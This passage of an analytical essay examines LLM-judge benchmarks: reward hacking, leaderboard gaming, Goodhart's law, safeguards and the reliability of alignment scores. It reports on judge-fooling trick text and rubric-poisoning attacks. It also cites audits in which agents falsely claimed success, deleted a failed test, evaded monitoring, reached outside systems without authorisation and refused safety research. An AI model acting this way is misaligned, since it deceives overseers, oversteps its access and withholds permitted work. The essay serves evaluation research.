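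Developers have begun to combine these methods in larger training runs. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two models trained to work as agents, describes searching for exploitable tasks before training, regularly auditing the logs during training, and using a grader that sets the reward for confirmed hacks to zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of recorded attempts throughout training. This is encouraging for a run of this size, but the figure excludes hacks the grader missed.

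## Does resistance to malicious submitters matter if few submitters are malicious?

The people who run a benchmark have limited time. They can spend it blocking tricks like the null model's or reducing the biases that ordinary tuning exploits. Nobody appears to have published a full argument for reducing the biases first, so most of the case for it is reconstructed from evidence gathered for other purposes.

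Two papers on AlpacaEval come closest to the two sides, though neither takes an extreme position. Zheng and colleagues write that the length and style biases affecting win rates are mostly "unintentional" and come from training data, but they don't count cases or estimate how much score inflation is unintended. They add that the publicity from a high win rate may tempt developers to manipulate length or style on purpose. They call for anti-cheating measures because of what an adversary could do, without relying on evidence that adversaries are common.

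Dubois and colleagues worry mainly that length will stop predicting quality once model builders "explicitly begin to optimize against the metric". Such builders act deliberately, even if they never write text to trick the judge. Dubois and colleagues also guarded against a cheater who cuts answers short, so they took both optimization and cheating seriously.

### The case for putting tuning first

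Nobody has caught a developer using judge-confusing text, but this is a weak reason to put tuning first, because cheating is hard to prove. In *The Benchmark Trap*, a philosophical critique of AI benchmarks, Branford and Kraft (2026) call widespread intentional misconduct "hard, if not impossible, to prove". One of their examples is FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems that Epoch AI created with funding from OpenAI. Both organizations kept the funding secret until OpenAI released its o3 model, and OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Branford and Kraft think this undermines trust in OpenAI's result, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI broke its promise.

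A related argument is that anyone who reads the outputs will notice a crude trick. That is true of the null model, but reading outputs is a defense, and it only works if someone does it. The argument is therefore a reason to prefer low-effort defenses to elaborate ones, but not to go without any. It also fails for subtler methods such as tuned preambles, which annotators could barely detect.

A company caught cheating might also lose more in reputation than it gained in rank. This argument, also a reconstruction, applies best to established companies and poorly to anonymous submitters or people betting on a leaderboard. In *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, Reiter doubts that it holds even for companies, arguing that AI vendors' valuations rise when they report good scores and don't fall when academics question those scores. Reiter gives no figures for this.

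The best argument for putting tuning first is that it affects many more entries than cheating does. In an invented example, 60 of a leaderboard's 100 entries have each gained 3 points through tuning, and one has gained 50 through trick text. Tuning then accounts for 180 of the 230 points of inflation, or 78%. However, equal gains don't change the order of the tuned models. The cheater could push every other model down a place. Developers probably differ in how much they tune, which can change the order, but total inflation still overstates tuning's damage to the ranking.

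Finally, a defense can create a new weakness, as AlpacaEval's length correction did when it raised the null model's score. But some defenses barely affect honest developers. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty to resist truncated answers, and it was weak enough that they found no effect on the scores of honest submissions.

### The case for defending against attacks anyway

An attack that nobody uses still shows how large a judge's errors can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) explains mathematically why this matters. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper treats a measured score as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are extremely rare, and a higher score still tends to mean higher quality. But if large errors are common enough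 compared with large differences in quality, a higher score goes with lower quality among the highest scores.

Suppose that one answer in 10,000 happens to confuse a judge into giving its top score. A developer who keeps the best of ten answers will encounter such an answer about 0.1% of the time. A developer who keeps the best of 10,000 will encounter one 63% of the time, and a training run that scores a million answers will produce about a hundred. A judge's rare, large errors therefore matter more as developers search harder for high scores, even if none of the developers is malicious.

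Training can produce such answers without an attacker, as Liu and colleagues found when a policy learned to invent rules and praise its own refusals. But a successful attack is a poor predictor of which flaw a policy will exploit first. Lyu and colleagues ran four experiments in which a rule blocked one of the patterns that fooled the judge. Exposure predicted the first pattern to take over in three of the four, while the judge's false-positive rate alone predicted it in none. Successful attacks therefore identify patterns that training might produce, but a developer still has to check which ones the policy does produce.

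Another argument for defenses is that a score doesn't reveal intent. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) splits a benchmark score into quality, bias and noise, as Wang and colleagues do. Its bias term combines the effects of leaked test questions, deliberate optimization and quirks of the benchmark, which can't be separated using the score alone. A benchmark also becomes less informative as developers learn to predict its questions or scoring. In the paper's formula, a question that is 50% exposed in this way loses half its power to tell models apart. Operators can correct a bias without knowing who exploited it, but they would rarely act if they had to prove intent first.

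The incentive to cheat may also grow. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) notes that leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption. If more money comes to depend on rankings, the past rate of cheating will not reliably predict the future rate. This is a forecast, not evidence of present cheating, but an operator would be wise to set up basic defenses before they are needed.

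### Four versions of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four kinds of failure under Goodhart's law. Separating them shows where the two routes to inflation overlap.

In regressional Goodhart, choosing the highest score also means choosing a favorable error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Taller players tend to be better, but the tallest candidate usually isn't the best. Similarly, a developer who publishes the highest of 27 scores is selecting partly for luck. This error is unavoidable, but anyone who knows how much luck affects the scores can estimate its size.

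In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Similarly, a judge that is accurate on ordinary answers may fail on the strange ones that appear late in reinforcement learning. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind of failure as harder to anticipate because it can begin abruptly.

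Causal Goodhart occurs when changing the measure does not change the goal, even though the two used to move together. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example, since making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative.

Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose goals differ from those of the person relying on the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include in this category cases where the reward itself changes people's behavior, which they call cobra effects. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

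Deliberate cheating is adversarial, and the null model also exploits an extremal failure, since its text is nothing like the answers used to check the judge. How to classify implicit optimization depends on whose measure is being optimized. When a developer uses a judge to choose between its own models, nobody is an adversary, and the failure is regressional, causal or extremal. From the viewpoint of a public leaderboard's operator, the same developer is responding to a reward the leaderboard created, so the failure is a cobra effect and therefore also adversarial, even if the developer trusts the judge completely.

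*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an earlier version of the scheme, argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful. This seems right for leaderboards, since the category can include both a null model's author and a developer who sincerely wants a better chatbot. The other three categories are more helpful for choosing a remedy. Fresh tests correct for luck, unusual test answers can reveal extremal failures, and comparing answers that differ only in length or formatting can reveal causal failures.

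### Is most score inflation unintended?

Most score inflation is probably unintended, but nobody has measured what share of it is deliberate. Researchers have instead measured how much particular methods can change a score under particular conditions.

| Method | Measured effect | Likely intent |
|---|---|---|
| Null model on AlpacaEval | 86.5% length-corrected win rate | Deliberate |
| Tuned preambles on Arena-Hard | Gain of 1.2 points | Deliberate |
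| Asking GPT-4 Turbo for detail instead of brevity on AlpacaEval | Gain of 41 points, or 10 after length correction | Either |
| Publishing the luckiest of 50 identical variants on Arena | Gain of about 11 to 14 rating points | Either |
| Training on Arena conversations, with GPT-4o as judge | Gain of 26 points, some of it possibly real | Either |
| Training students on GPT-4o's or Gemini's answers, then using the same models as judges | Leakage score of 23.6% | Usually unintended |
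| Training Llama 3.1 8B against a pairwise judge | 90.8% win rate in creative writing | Unintended |

These figures can't be added up and divided into shares. Some are in percentage points, one is a relative difference between judges, and one is on Arena's rating scale. Several may include real improvements in quality. The effects can also overlap. A model trained on GPT-4o's answers may pick up their length along with the rest of their style, in which case adding the effects would count the same points twice.

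Most importantly, the table gives the size of each effect but not how often it occurs. In the earlier example, tuning caused 78% of the inflation when one entry in 100 cheated. If five entries had cheated, deliberate cheating would have caused 250 of the 430 points of inflation, or 58%. Which of the two causes more inflation therefore depends on the number of cheaters, which nobody knows.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines scores from different benchmarks into a single estimate of each model's capability, looked for signs of gaming across many benchmarks. It compared estimates based on benchmarks that developers might have optimized for with estimates based on other benchmarks. The differences were not much larger than those between random groups of benchmarks, so there was no statistically significant evidence that developers had optimized for particular benchmarks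 or reported scores selectively. This is mildly reassuring, but the test would miss inflation that raised all of a model's scores by a similar amount.

The distinction between intended and unintended inflation is sometimes unclear. A developer may notice that headings raise a judge's score and keep them, believing that users like headings too. Whether that counts as intentional inflation depends on what the developer believed, which even complete training records might not show.

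Better data could narrow the range. An operator could choose entries at random and inspect their outputs and the systems that produced them. If an audit of 100 entries found no cheating, the true rate would probably be below 3%, at 95% confidence. That estimate would cover only the kinds of cheating the auditors could recognize.

To measure tuning, researchers would need the original judge's scores for every version a developer tried, including discarded ones. They would also need an unrelated judge and people to score those versions on new prompts. Inflation would appear as gains in the original judge's scores that were absent from the other scores. Records of which scores influenced the developer's decisions would help show whether the tuning was deliberate.

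*Performance Manipulation* (2026) used about 1,500 public scripts from 28 machine-learning contests on Kaggle to estimate how much of each participant's effort was creative and how much was mechanical. Extracting titles like "Doctor" from passengers' names to help infer their age and social status counts as creative, while taking the logarithm of a variable counts as mechanical. Neither is cheating, but a similar analysis of training records might separate work on a model's abilities from work on a judge's preferences. The companies at the top of the leaderboards rarely publish such records.

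### What formal models add

Strategic classification is the study of how people change their behavior in response to a published decision rule. For instance, if a bank announces that it favors applicants who have lived at one address for years, some people may delay moving without becoming any more likely to repay a loan. A leaderboard adds direct competition, because one model can rise only if another falls.

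*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models this competition as a leader-follower game. The benchmark's designer moves first by choosing how to test models. Each developer then decides how much effort to put into training that raises its model's score. The model in rank r earns a reward R(r), such as publicity or customers, and effort e costs c(e).

The game is in equilibrium if no developer could do better by changing only its own effort. Chen and colleagues prove that, when developers don't choose at random, an equilibrium exists only if the following holds for every rank below first:

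c(e_r) ≥ R(r − 1) − R(r)

Here e_r is the effort the model in rank r would need to overtake the one above it if nobody else made any effort. The condition is that overtaking costs at least as much as it earns. When it holds, the only equilibrium is for nobody to put any effort into the benchmark, and the ranking matches the models' true quality.

Suppose instead that first place is worth $10 million more than second, and the second-ranked developer can reach it for $1 million. That developer will spend the money. The former leader then has a reason to spend slightly more to regain first place, which would waste its rival's spending. If the rival gives up, the leader can stop spending too, and the cycle begins again. Chen and colleagues therefore write that benchmark-specific training "need not be a sign of cheating or wrongdoing".

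Their remedy is to train every model equally before the test, which also makes further gains harder. They tested this with five sizes of Qwen2.5 on Winogrande, a set of questions about what pronouns refer to. One model would have needed only 18 extra steps to overtake another without shared training, but at least 384,668 after 3,000 shared steps. The second figure is a long extrapolation from curves fitted to only about 3,000 steps of training.

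The proof also assumes that a better model scores higher than a worse one after equal effort. Trick text violates that assumption because it can let a null model, which has no ability, beat every honest entry. So the result about tuning applies only to a benchmark that already resists deliberate cheating, which is a good reason not to neglect basic defenses.

Competition among the leading models may be making the problem worse. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found in Arena data that the leading models are increasingly close together and that developers improve most in the categories where they trail. When models are close, a small improvement is enough to overtake a rival, and the paper's model of this competition predicts that developers will continually invest in benchmark performance. However, the Arena data don't show how much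 of the improvement was real.

Developers can also shift their effort without anyone meaning to deceive. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model a lab that works on whatever raises its benchmark score most cheaply, and ask how the designer should weight each question. For a single question, the best weight is

v = xw / (x + rs)

where w is the social value of improving on the question, x is how easily effort improves the score, s is the noise in the result, and r is the lab's dislike of risk. If x and rs are equal, the question should get half the weight its value alone would suggest. The model doesn't include judges' biases, but its logic carries over. If a judge rewards headings, and adding headings is easier than improving an answer's accuracy, labs will tend to add headings.

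Gordienko and colleagues instead calculate, for each model, the smallest number of tasks whose test data a cheating developer would have to train on to top the leaderboard. They treat each task as a voter and each model as a candidate, so training on a task's test data is like bribing a voter to rank one candidate first. Their analysis covers benchmarks made up of many tasks with fixed answers, not ones scored by LLM judges.

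The answer depends on how the leaderboard combines task scores. With a simple average, a cheater can concentrate on the tasks with the most room for improvement. On a hypothetical ten-task leaderboard, a model averaging 70% trails a leader averaging 80% by 100 points in total. If the model's two weakest scores are 40% and 45%, training on those two tasks until it scores 100% on both adds 115 points and puts it in first place.

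The alternative they found hardest to manipulate is the mean win rate. A model's win rate on a task is the share of models it matches or beats, with no judge involved, and the leaderboard averages these shares across tasks. A large gain on one task therefore helps a model only to the extent that it moves the model past rivals.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median needed under simple average | Median needed under mean win rate |
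|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 24 | 13 | 22 |
| MMLU | 57 | 16 | 44.5 |

These medians describe a typical model, but models already near the top need to train on fewer tasks. On MMLU, 14% of models could reach first place under the simple average by training on at most five subjects, compared with 5% under the mean win rate. The analysis favors the cheater by assuming that training on a task always produces a perfect score and never harms performance on other tasks.

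Finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to cheat on is NP-hard under the mean win rate, so no known method can solve every large case efficiently. This gives little protection in practice, since Gordienko and colleagues solved the problem exactly for both benchmarks with standard software. Adding more tasks wouldn't necessarily help a benchmark with an LLM judge, because one piece of trick text can work on nearly every prompt.

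### Safeguards

Some safeguards work whatever the developer intended. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) studies a rule under which a developer ranks its own models before the leaderboard publishes their scores. If the developer ranks model A above model B, B's published score can't exceed A's. A developer with 27 identical variants would have to guess which one would be luckiest, so submitting all 27 would bring no expected advantage. The rule is less reliable when a developer cares about only one of its models. For example, a developer competing to have the top open model might rank its open model first regardless of quality, so that a weak result for another model couldn't lower the open model's score.

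Checks for identical answers and template markup are a sensible first step because they take little effort and rarely affect honest entries. Most of the remaining effort should probably go toward measuring and reducing the judge's biases, since tuning can exploit them in every entry.

| Safeguard | Effect on deliberate cheating | Effect on implicit optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Check for identical answers and template markup | Blocks crude tricks | None |
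| Have the operator generate the answers | Exposes null models but not hidden preambles | None |
| Correct for length and style | Can raise the score of short trick text | Reduces known biases |
| Add a judge from an unrelated family | Helps only if the trick doesn't carry over | Reduces leakage but not shared biases |
| Publish the scores of all variants | Reveals selective reporting | Lets readers estimate the role of luck |
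| Train all models equally before testing | Doesn't stop trick text | Makes fixed-answer comparisons fairer |
| Have people grade answers to new prompts | Exposes answers that are plainly bad | Reveals biases that people don't share |

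## How far can an alignment score from a judge be trusted?

Developers and evaluators also use LLM judges to score how aligned a model is, meaning how well its behavior matches what people want from it. A reader may take this score to mean that people prefer the model's answers, that the model is safe and truthful, or that it has improved since its last version. Votes can support a claim about preference. Claims about safety and truthfulness need tests with checkable results, and a claim of improvement requires giving both versions the same test and judge.

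### What a preference score leaves out

*Style Outweighs Substance* tests whether a judge's preferences track more concrete measures of alignment. It combines 19 existing benchmarks with known answers into SOS-Bench, which covers world knowledge, instruction following and safety as stand-ins for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, respectively. The paper proposes that one model is better aligned than another if it does better on all three. This definition is concrete but narrow, because a model can know a fact and still lie about it, and a model that refuses too many requests can do well on some safety tests. It also doesn't rank two models when one is safer and the other knows more.

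The researchers first compared existing benchmarks, using eight leading models. HELM and LiveBench, two collections of questions with known answers, correlated at 0.94. Arena-Hard correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM. With only eight models, the true value behind that 0.40 could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. This comparison is too weak to support the paper's statement that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with safety, knowledge and instruction following.

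Its training results are more informative. The researchers took models based on Llama 3 8B that could already follow instructions and trained them further with direct preference optimization. The table shows scores before and after this step for models that started from two different datasets.

| Measure | Tulu | Magpie |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, scored by an LLM judge | 4.3 → 12.4 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
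| World knowledge | 25.5 → 24.5 | 23.6 → 21.8 |
| Instruction following | 43.8 → 44.5 | 36.6 → 38.5 |
| Safety | 50.6 → 51.0 | 43.9 → 48.9 |

The judge's score more than doubled for both models. Safety improved clearly only for the Magpie model, the changes in instruction following were within the margin of error, and both models lost some knowledge. A developer who reported only the Arena-Hard scores could have claimed a large improvement in alignment, even though SOS-Bench shows only a small gain in safety and a small loss of knowledge.

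The researchers also asked judges to rate each answer's style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, along with its overall quality. Across four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic, the average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. A judge that gives an answer a high overall score may also give it a high mark for style as a result, so these correlations don't prove that style determined the verdicts.

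A rewriting experiment gives better evidence about cause. The researchers altered every answer from their top model in one way at a time and had GPT-4o-mini judge the results. Changing one important fact in each answer, for example from "always" to "never", lowered the Arena-Hard score by 13%. Making the answers sarcastic lowered it by 96%, and compressing them lowered it by 63%. The changes differed in size, since sarcasm affected the whole answer and the error only one statement, but most users would probably prefer a sarcastic answer to one that reverses a key fact.

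These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers caution against applying their results to every judged benchmark.

### Do current judges do better?

Lukassen and colleagues' results show that current judges are still very sensitive to tone. Judges can also miss serious errors when they grade agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, in which the agent could change customers' records. The benchmark scored the agent by comparing the final records with the correct ones, whereas an LLM judge read the transcript and decided whether the agent had succeeded.

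The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked again, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of tasks. Getting the same verdict twice is therefore almost no evidence that the verdict is right. In 11 tasks, the agent made a change that the rules prohibited. The judge passed 10 or all 11 of these, depending on the setup, and giving it the written policy didn't help. A stronger judge still passed six. A simple program that checked whether a change should have happened, and whether one did, caught all 11.

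Eleven cases are too few to estimate an error rate precisely, and the program works only when someone can specify in advance whether a change should happen. But where such a record exists, it supports a safety claim better than a judge's reading of the conversation does.

Even predicting preferences is difficult. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, has members of the public in the UK and US talk to two anonymous models and choose the better one. In Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, models trained to predict these choices from the conversations were right about 66% of the time. Having an LLM judge read both conversations and pick a winner changed this by only about a point. The other 34% of choices may be noise or may depend on something the predictors couldn't detect.

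Preference and quality also still diverge. Prolific found that reasoning models earned top marks for helpfulness and trustworthiness but ranked in the bottom half for preference, perhaps because people found them clinical. Arena now separates the two to some extent with a leaderboard, launched in July 2026, that factors in the factual accuracy of answers as well as votes.

### When users liked a worse model

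On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that the new version was too flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it.

According to passages from OpenAI's account quoted by Willison (2025), the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also notes that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

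Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations found no major problem, and in A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one, people seemed to like the update. Human testers came closest to catching the sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary of the episode, says that OpenAI had told them to focus on tone and style without explicitly mentioning sycophancy. Some still reported that the model seemed slightly "off", but the company released it because of the A/B results.

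OpenAI used evidence about what users preferred as a substitute for evidence about how the model behaved. The new reward came from users, so this wasn't a case of a policy fooling an LLM judge. The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both depended on whether users liked the model in the short term. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to expand its evaluations and let more users test models before release. More testers would help only if someone asked them about flattery or took their vague complaints seriously.

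### How much do people reward flattery?

People reward flattery a little, according to Prolific's data, which cover about 49,000 votes on 51 models. The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation advantage in each feature changed the odds of winning. The last column adjusts for the general strength of the models that wrote the answers.

| Feature | Change in odds, all votes | Change in odds, model strength held constant |
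|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | × 1.49 | × 1.28 |
| Sycophancy | × 1.33 | × 1.12 |
| Length | × 0.94 | × 0.96 |

If two answers are otherwise equal, the more flattering one has a 57% chance of winning at odds of 1.33 and a 53% chance at odds of 1.12. Prolific attributes about 60% of the overall effect to differences between models rather than to flattery itself. Achieving the user's goal mattered more than flattery. Longer answers had no advantage, unlike in the older human votes, perhaps because the models and participants were different.

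A 3-point advantage can matter more in training than on a leaderboard. When Prolific adjusted its ranking for sycophancy, length and unsupported confidence, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the old one. But training can reinforce a small advantage many times, and a reward model that learns from all the votes without accounting for model strength would also overestimate how much people value flattery. If every developer trained with such a reward model, all models could become more flattering while their ranks stayed the same.

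Prolific found no sign of this, since newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. However, LLM judges scored these conversations for sycophancy. Judges may also make the training problem worse, because those tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose sycophantic answers much more often than people did.

### Arena's Alignment Index

Several measures are now designed to score behavior directly. On October 8, 2026, Arena introduced its Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions with real users. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the behaviors the index covers: taking actions the user didn't request, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and falsely claiming to have finished a task.

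These are much closer to what people mean by alignment than a general preference vote is. Arena reported that scores were improving across model generations and named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models. It also found that leading models still deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they hadn't run.

How far the index can be trusted depends on who or what grades the sessions. Arena's methodology for its agent leaderboard, an older ranking, describes signals from users and from the computer. Users can mark a task as a success or failure, praise the result, complain or ask for a correction. The computer signals include whether the agent recovered from a failed command or tried to use a tool that didn't exist. Arena assigns models to sessions at random so that no model systematically gets easier tasks.

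That methodology does not specify who grades the behaviors in the Alignment Index or how often the grades match human grades. User feedback alone would be a poor way to detect a false claim of success, because a user who believes the claim may click "approve". Detecting one requires comparing what the agent said with what it did. With 90,000 sessions to check, an LLM judge is the obvious candidate, but Im's results show that a judge can read a transcript and still miss a prohibited action.

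The index is therefore good evidence that such failures occur, since anyone with the transcript can verify that a model deleted a file. It is weaker evidence that the third-ranked model is better aligned than the sixth, and the claim that models have improved depends on the grader treating old and new models alike.

Arena calls itself a neutral third party, but it also sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. Nothing suggests that this has affected the index. A more practical concern is that developers could train toward whatever the index rewards. Arena has shown that this works for images. It trained image models on 5 million of its users' votes, combined with rubric-based rewards, and moved one of them to second place on its own leaderboard. The model's images may have been better, but a leaderboard based on the same kind of votes can't establish that.

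### A safety ranking with an automated grader

The grading is clearer in Arena's agent safety ranking of December 2026. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reported that Arena selected 735 dangerous requests, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. Fifteen open-weight models attempted each request five times in an isolated environment, and other models graded whether the fifteen had helped.

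The models helped in about 15% of attempts on average, ranging from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. On average, 28.8% of requests succeeded at least once in five attempts, so a score from a single attempt would understate the risk from a persistent user.

A grader also needs to see the agent's actions. In 29.5% of cases, the model refused only after using a tool. These cases would have looked like ordinary refusals to a grader that read only the final message.

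Grading errors matter most for the safest models. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 2% of safe attempts and misses 20% of harmful ones. A model with a true harmful rate of 2.1% would then get a measured rate of 3.6%, about 1.7 times the true rate, while a model with a true rate of 54% would get 44.1%. These two models would still be ranked correctly, but two models at 3% and 4% could easily switch places.

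### Automated audits of alignment

Developers and government institutes also use models to audit other models. Petri, a common open-source tool, uses one model to create test scenarios and play the roles other than that of the tested model, and another to score the transcripts. The UK's AI Security Institute built on Petri to test whether models would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company.

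UK AISI found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. Refusal isn't sabotage, but safety researchers don't want it either, so anyone designing a single alignment score would have to decide how much it counts. Both models could also tell tests from real use when asked. A model that can do this might behave better during a test, and even a perfect judge would then score only its test behavior. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit in its own simulated audits, where leaving out transcripts in which a model mentions being tested does not rule out that it noticed without saying so.

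Auditing records of past behavior avoids some of these problems. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) analyzed 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success, each in about 2% of sessions. In one case, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

The largest such audit shows how much the result depends on which transcripts the grader receives. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, because a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search missed, from tests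 that also had internet access.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This process found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four is encouraging, but a process that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Planting realistic fake incidents among the transcripts would give a better estimate of how many the process misses.

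Claude was also reviewing the behavior of other Claude models. Arena reported in September 2026 that LLM judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did. That bias may not carry over to spotting a break-in, which is a different task from choosing a favorite answer, but a reviewer from another model family would be a useful check. A good audit result would also be much less reassuring if the developer had used a similar grader as a reward during training, because the model may have learned to satisfy that grader.

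### A small change to the rubric

A judge's standards can also change without any change to the model behind it. Developers often revise a rubric to make it clearer, then check on a benchmark that the judge still agrees with people. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, showed that a revised rubric can pass this check and still make the judge worse elsewhere. They call this rubric-induced preference drift and define it with two conditions, where R is the old rubric and R′ the new one:

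- On the benchmark: agreement(R′) ≥ agreement(R) − ε
- On the target task: agreement(R′) < agreement(R) − τ

Agreement is the share of answer pairs on which the judge matches a trusted reference, ε is a small tolerance, and τ is the size of drop that counts as drift. For example, a new rubric could keep agreement at 80% on the benchmark but lower it from 78% to 60% on the task the developer cares about. Someone who checked only the benchmark would approve the rubric.

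To find such rubrics, the researchers had one language model, DeepSeek-V3, repeatedly revise a rubric for another, Qwen3 14B, which acted as the judge. They showed DeepSeek-V3 real mistakes from the benchmark so that its revisions would preserve or improve performance there. For the target task, they showed it correct verdicts mislabeled as mistakes. DeepSeek-V3's task was to improve the rubric, and nothing in its input revealed that half of the feedback was reversed. The researchers discarded any version that did worse than the original on the benchmark. Of the remaining versions, they kept the one that most reduced the judge's performance on the target task.

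The final rubrics looked like ordinary revisions, but they reduced the judge's accuracy on the target task by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness. The researchers then trained policies on pairs of answers that judges had labeled. The policies learned the judge's altered preferences, and the researchers report lasting changes in the policies' behavior.

The search was designed to cause harm and used examples from the target task, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to the effect of a typical edit. Someone with access to the rubric could cause this kind of drift deliberately to influence a model, or a developer could cause it by accident by repeatedly revising a rubric to fit one benchmark. In either case, the remedy is to test each new rubric against human labels from the task where it will be used.

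### Which checks help?

Scoring alignment with a judge that wasn't used in training is a sensible minimum, but that judge may share the training judge's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues' policy, which refused requests by citing invented rules, also fooled a judge it had never encountered. In Wang and colleagues' CHERRL experiments, a separate benchmark that was also scored by a judge failed to detect much of the damage. A different kind of evidence is often more useful than a different judge. Im's program caught every prohibited change because it checked the records rather than the agent's account of them.

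Human review helps most when people also examine transcripts that the judge did not flag. Suppose a judge flags 200 of 10,000 sessions, and reviewers confirm 180 of them. The reviewers have found 20 false alarms, but they don't know how many cases the judge missed. If they then check 300 random unflagged sessions and find no problems, the rate of problems among all unflagged sessions is probably below 1%. The judge could still have missed up to 98 cases, more than half as many as it correctly flagged.

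High average agreement can hide this weakness. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tests 37 kinds of alignment behavior in long conversations that pressure the model. Its main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, gave scores that correlated at 0.84 with those of 50 human participants. Agreement was weaker on individual criteria. The F1 score, which falls when a judge misses cases or raises false alarms, was 0.66 for criteria describing good behavior and only 0.33 for those describing failures. Failures were less common, which makes a high F1 score harder to reach, but they are what a safety test most needs to detect.

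A panel of judges reduces errors only to the extent that the judges make different ones. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If half of each judge's errors instead come from a shared bias, so that all three are wrong together in 10% of cases, the majority is right about 87% of the time. Adding more judges with the same bias cannot raise this above 90%. If the judges share all their errors, the panel is no better than one judge.

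Shared errors seem to be common. The four judges in *Style Outweighs Substance* came from two companies, but all gave overall scores that closely followed their style scores. Ding and colleagues found that combining judges reduced rubric drift but did not eliminate it. Choosing judges from unrelated families removes only one source of shared error.

Judges also need to be revalidated as models change. A judge checked against answers from 2024 may never have been tested on the kinds of mistakes that current agents make. Small biases matter more as models become more alike. Prolific found that the share of contests decided by surface features had risen from 6.6% toward 9%, because more pairs were nearly equal in substance.

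Replacing an outdated judge also makes it harder to tell whether models have improved. Suppose an old judge gave last year's model 90 points and a new judge gives this year's model 93. If the new judge would have given the old model 94, the apparent gain of 3 points is really a loss of 1. Arena plans to retire signals from its agent leaderboard as they become less relevant, and it published updated definitions on November 18, 2026. A developer comparing models across such a change should have the new judge score the old model's sessions too, and have people check a sample from both versions.
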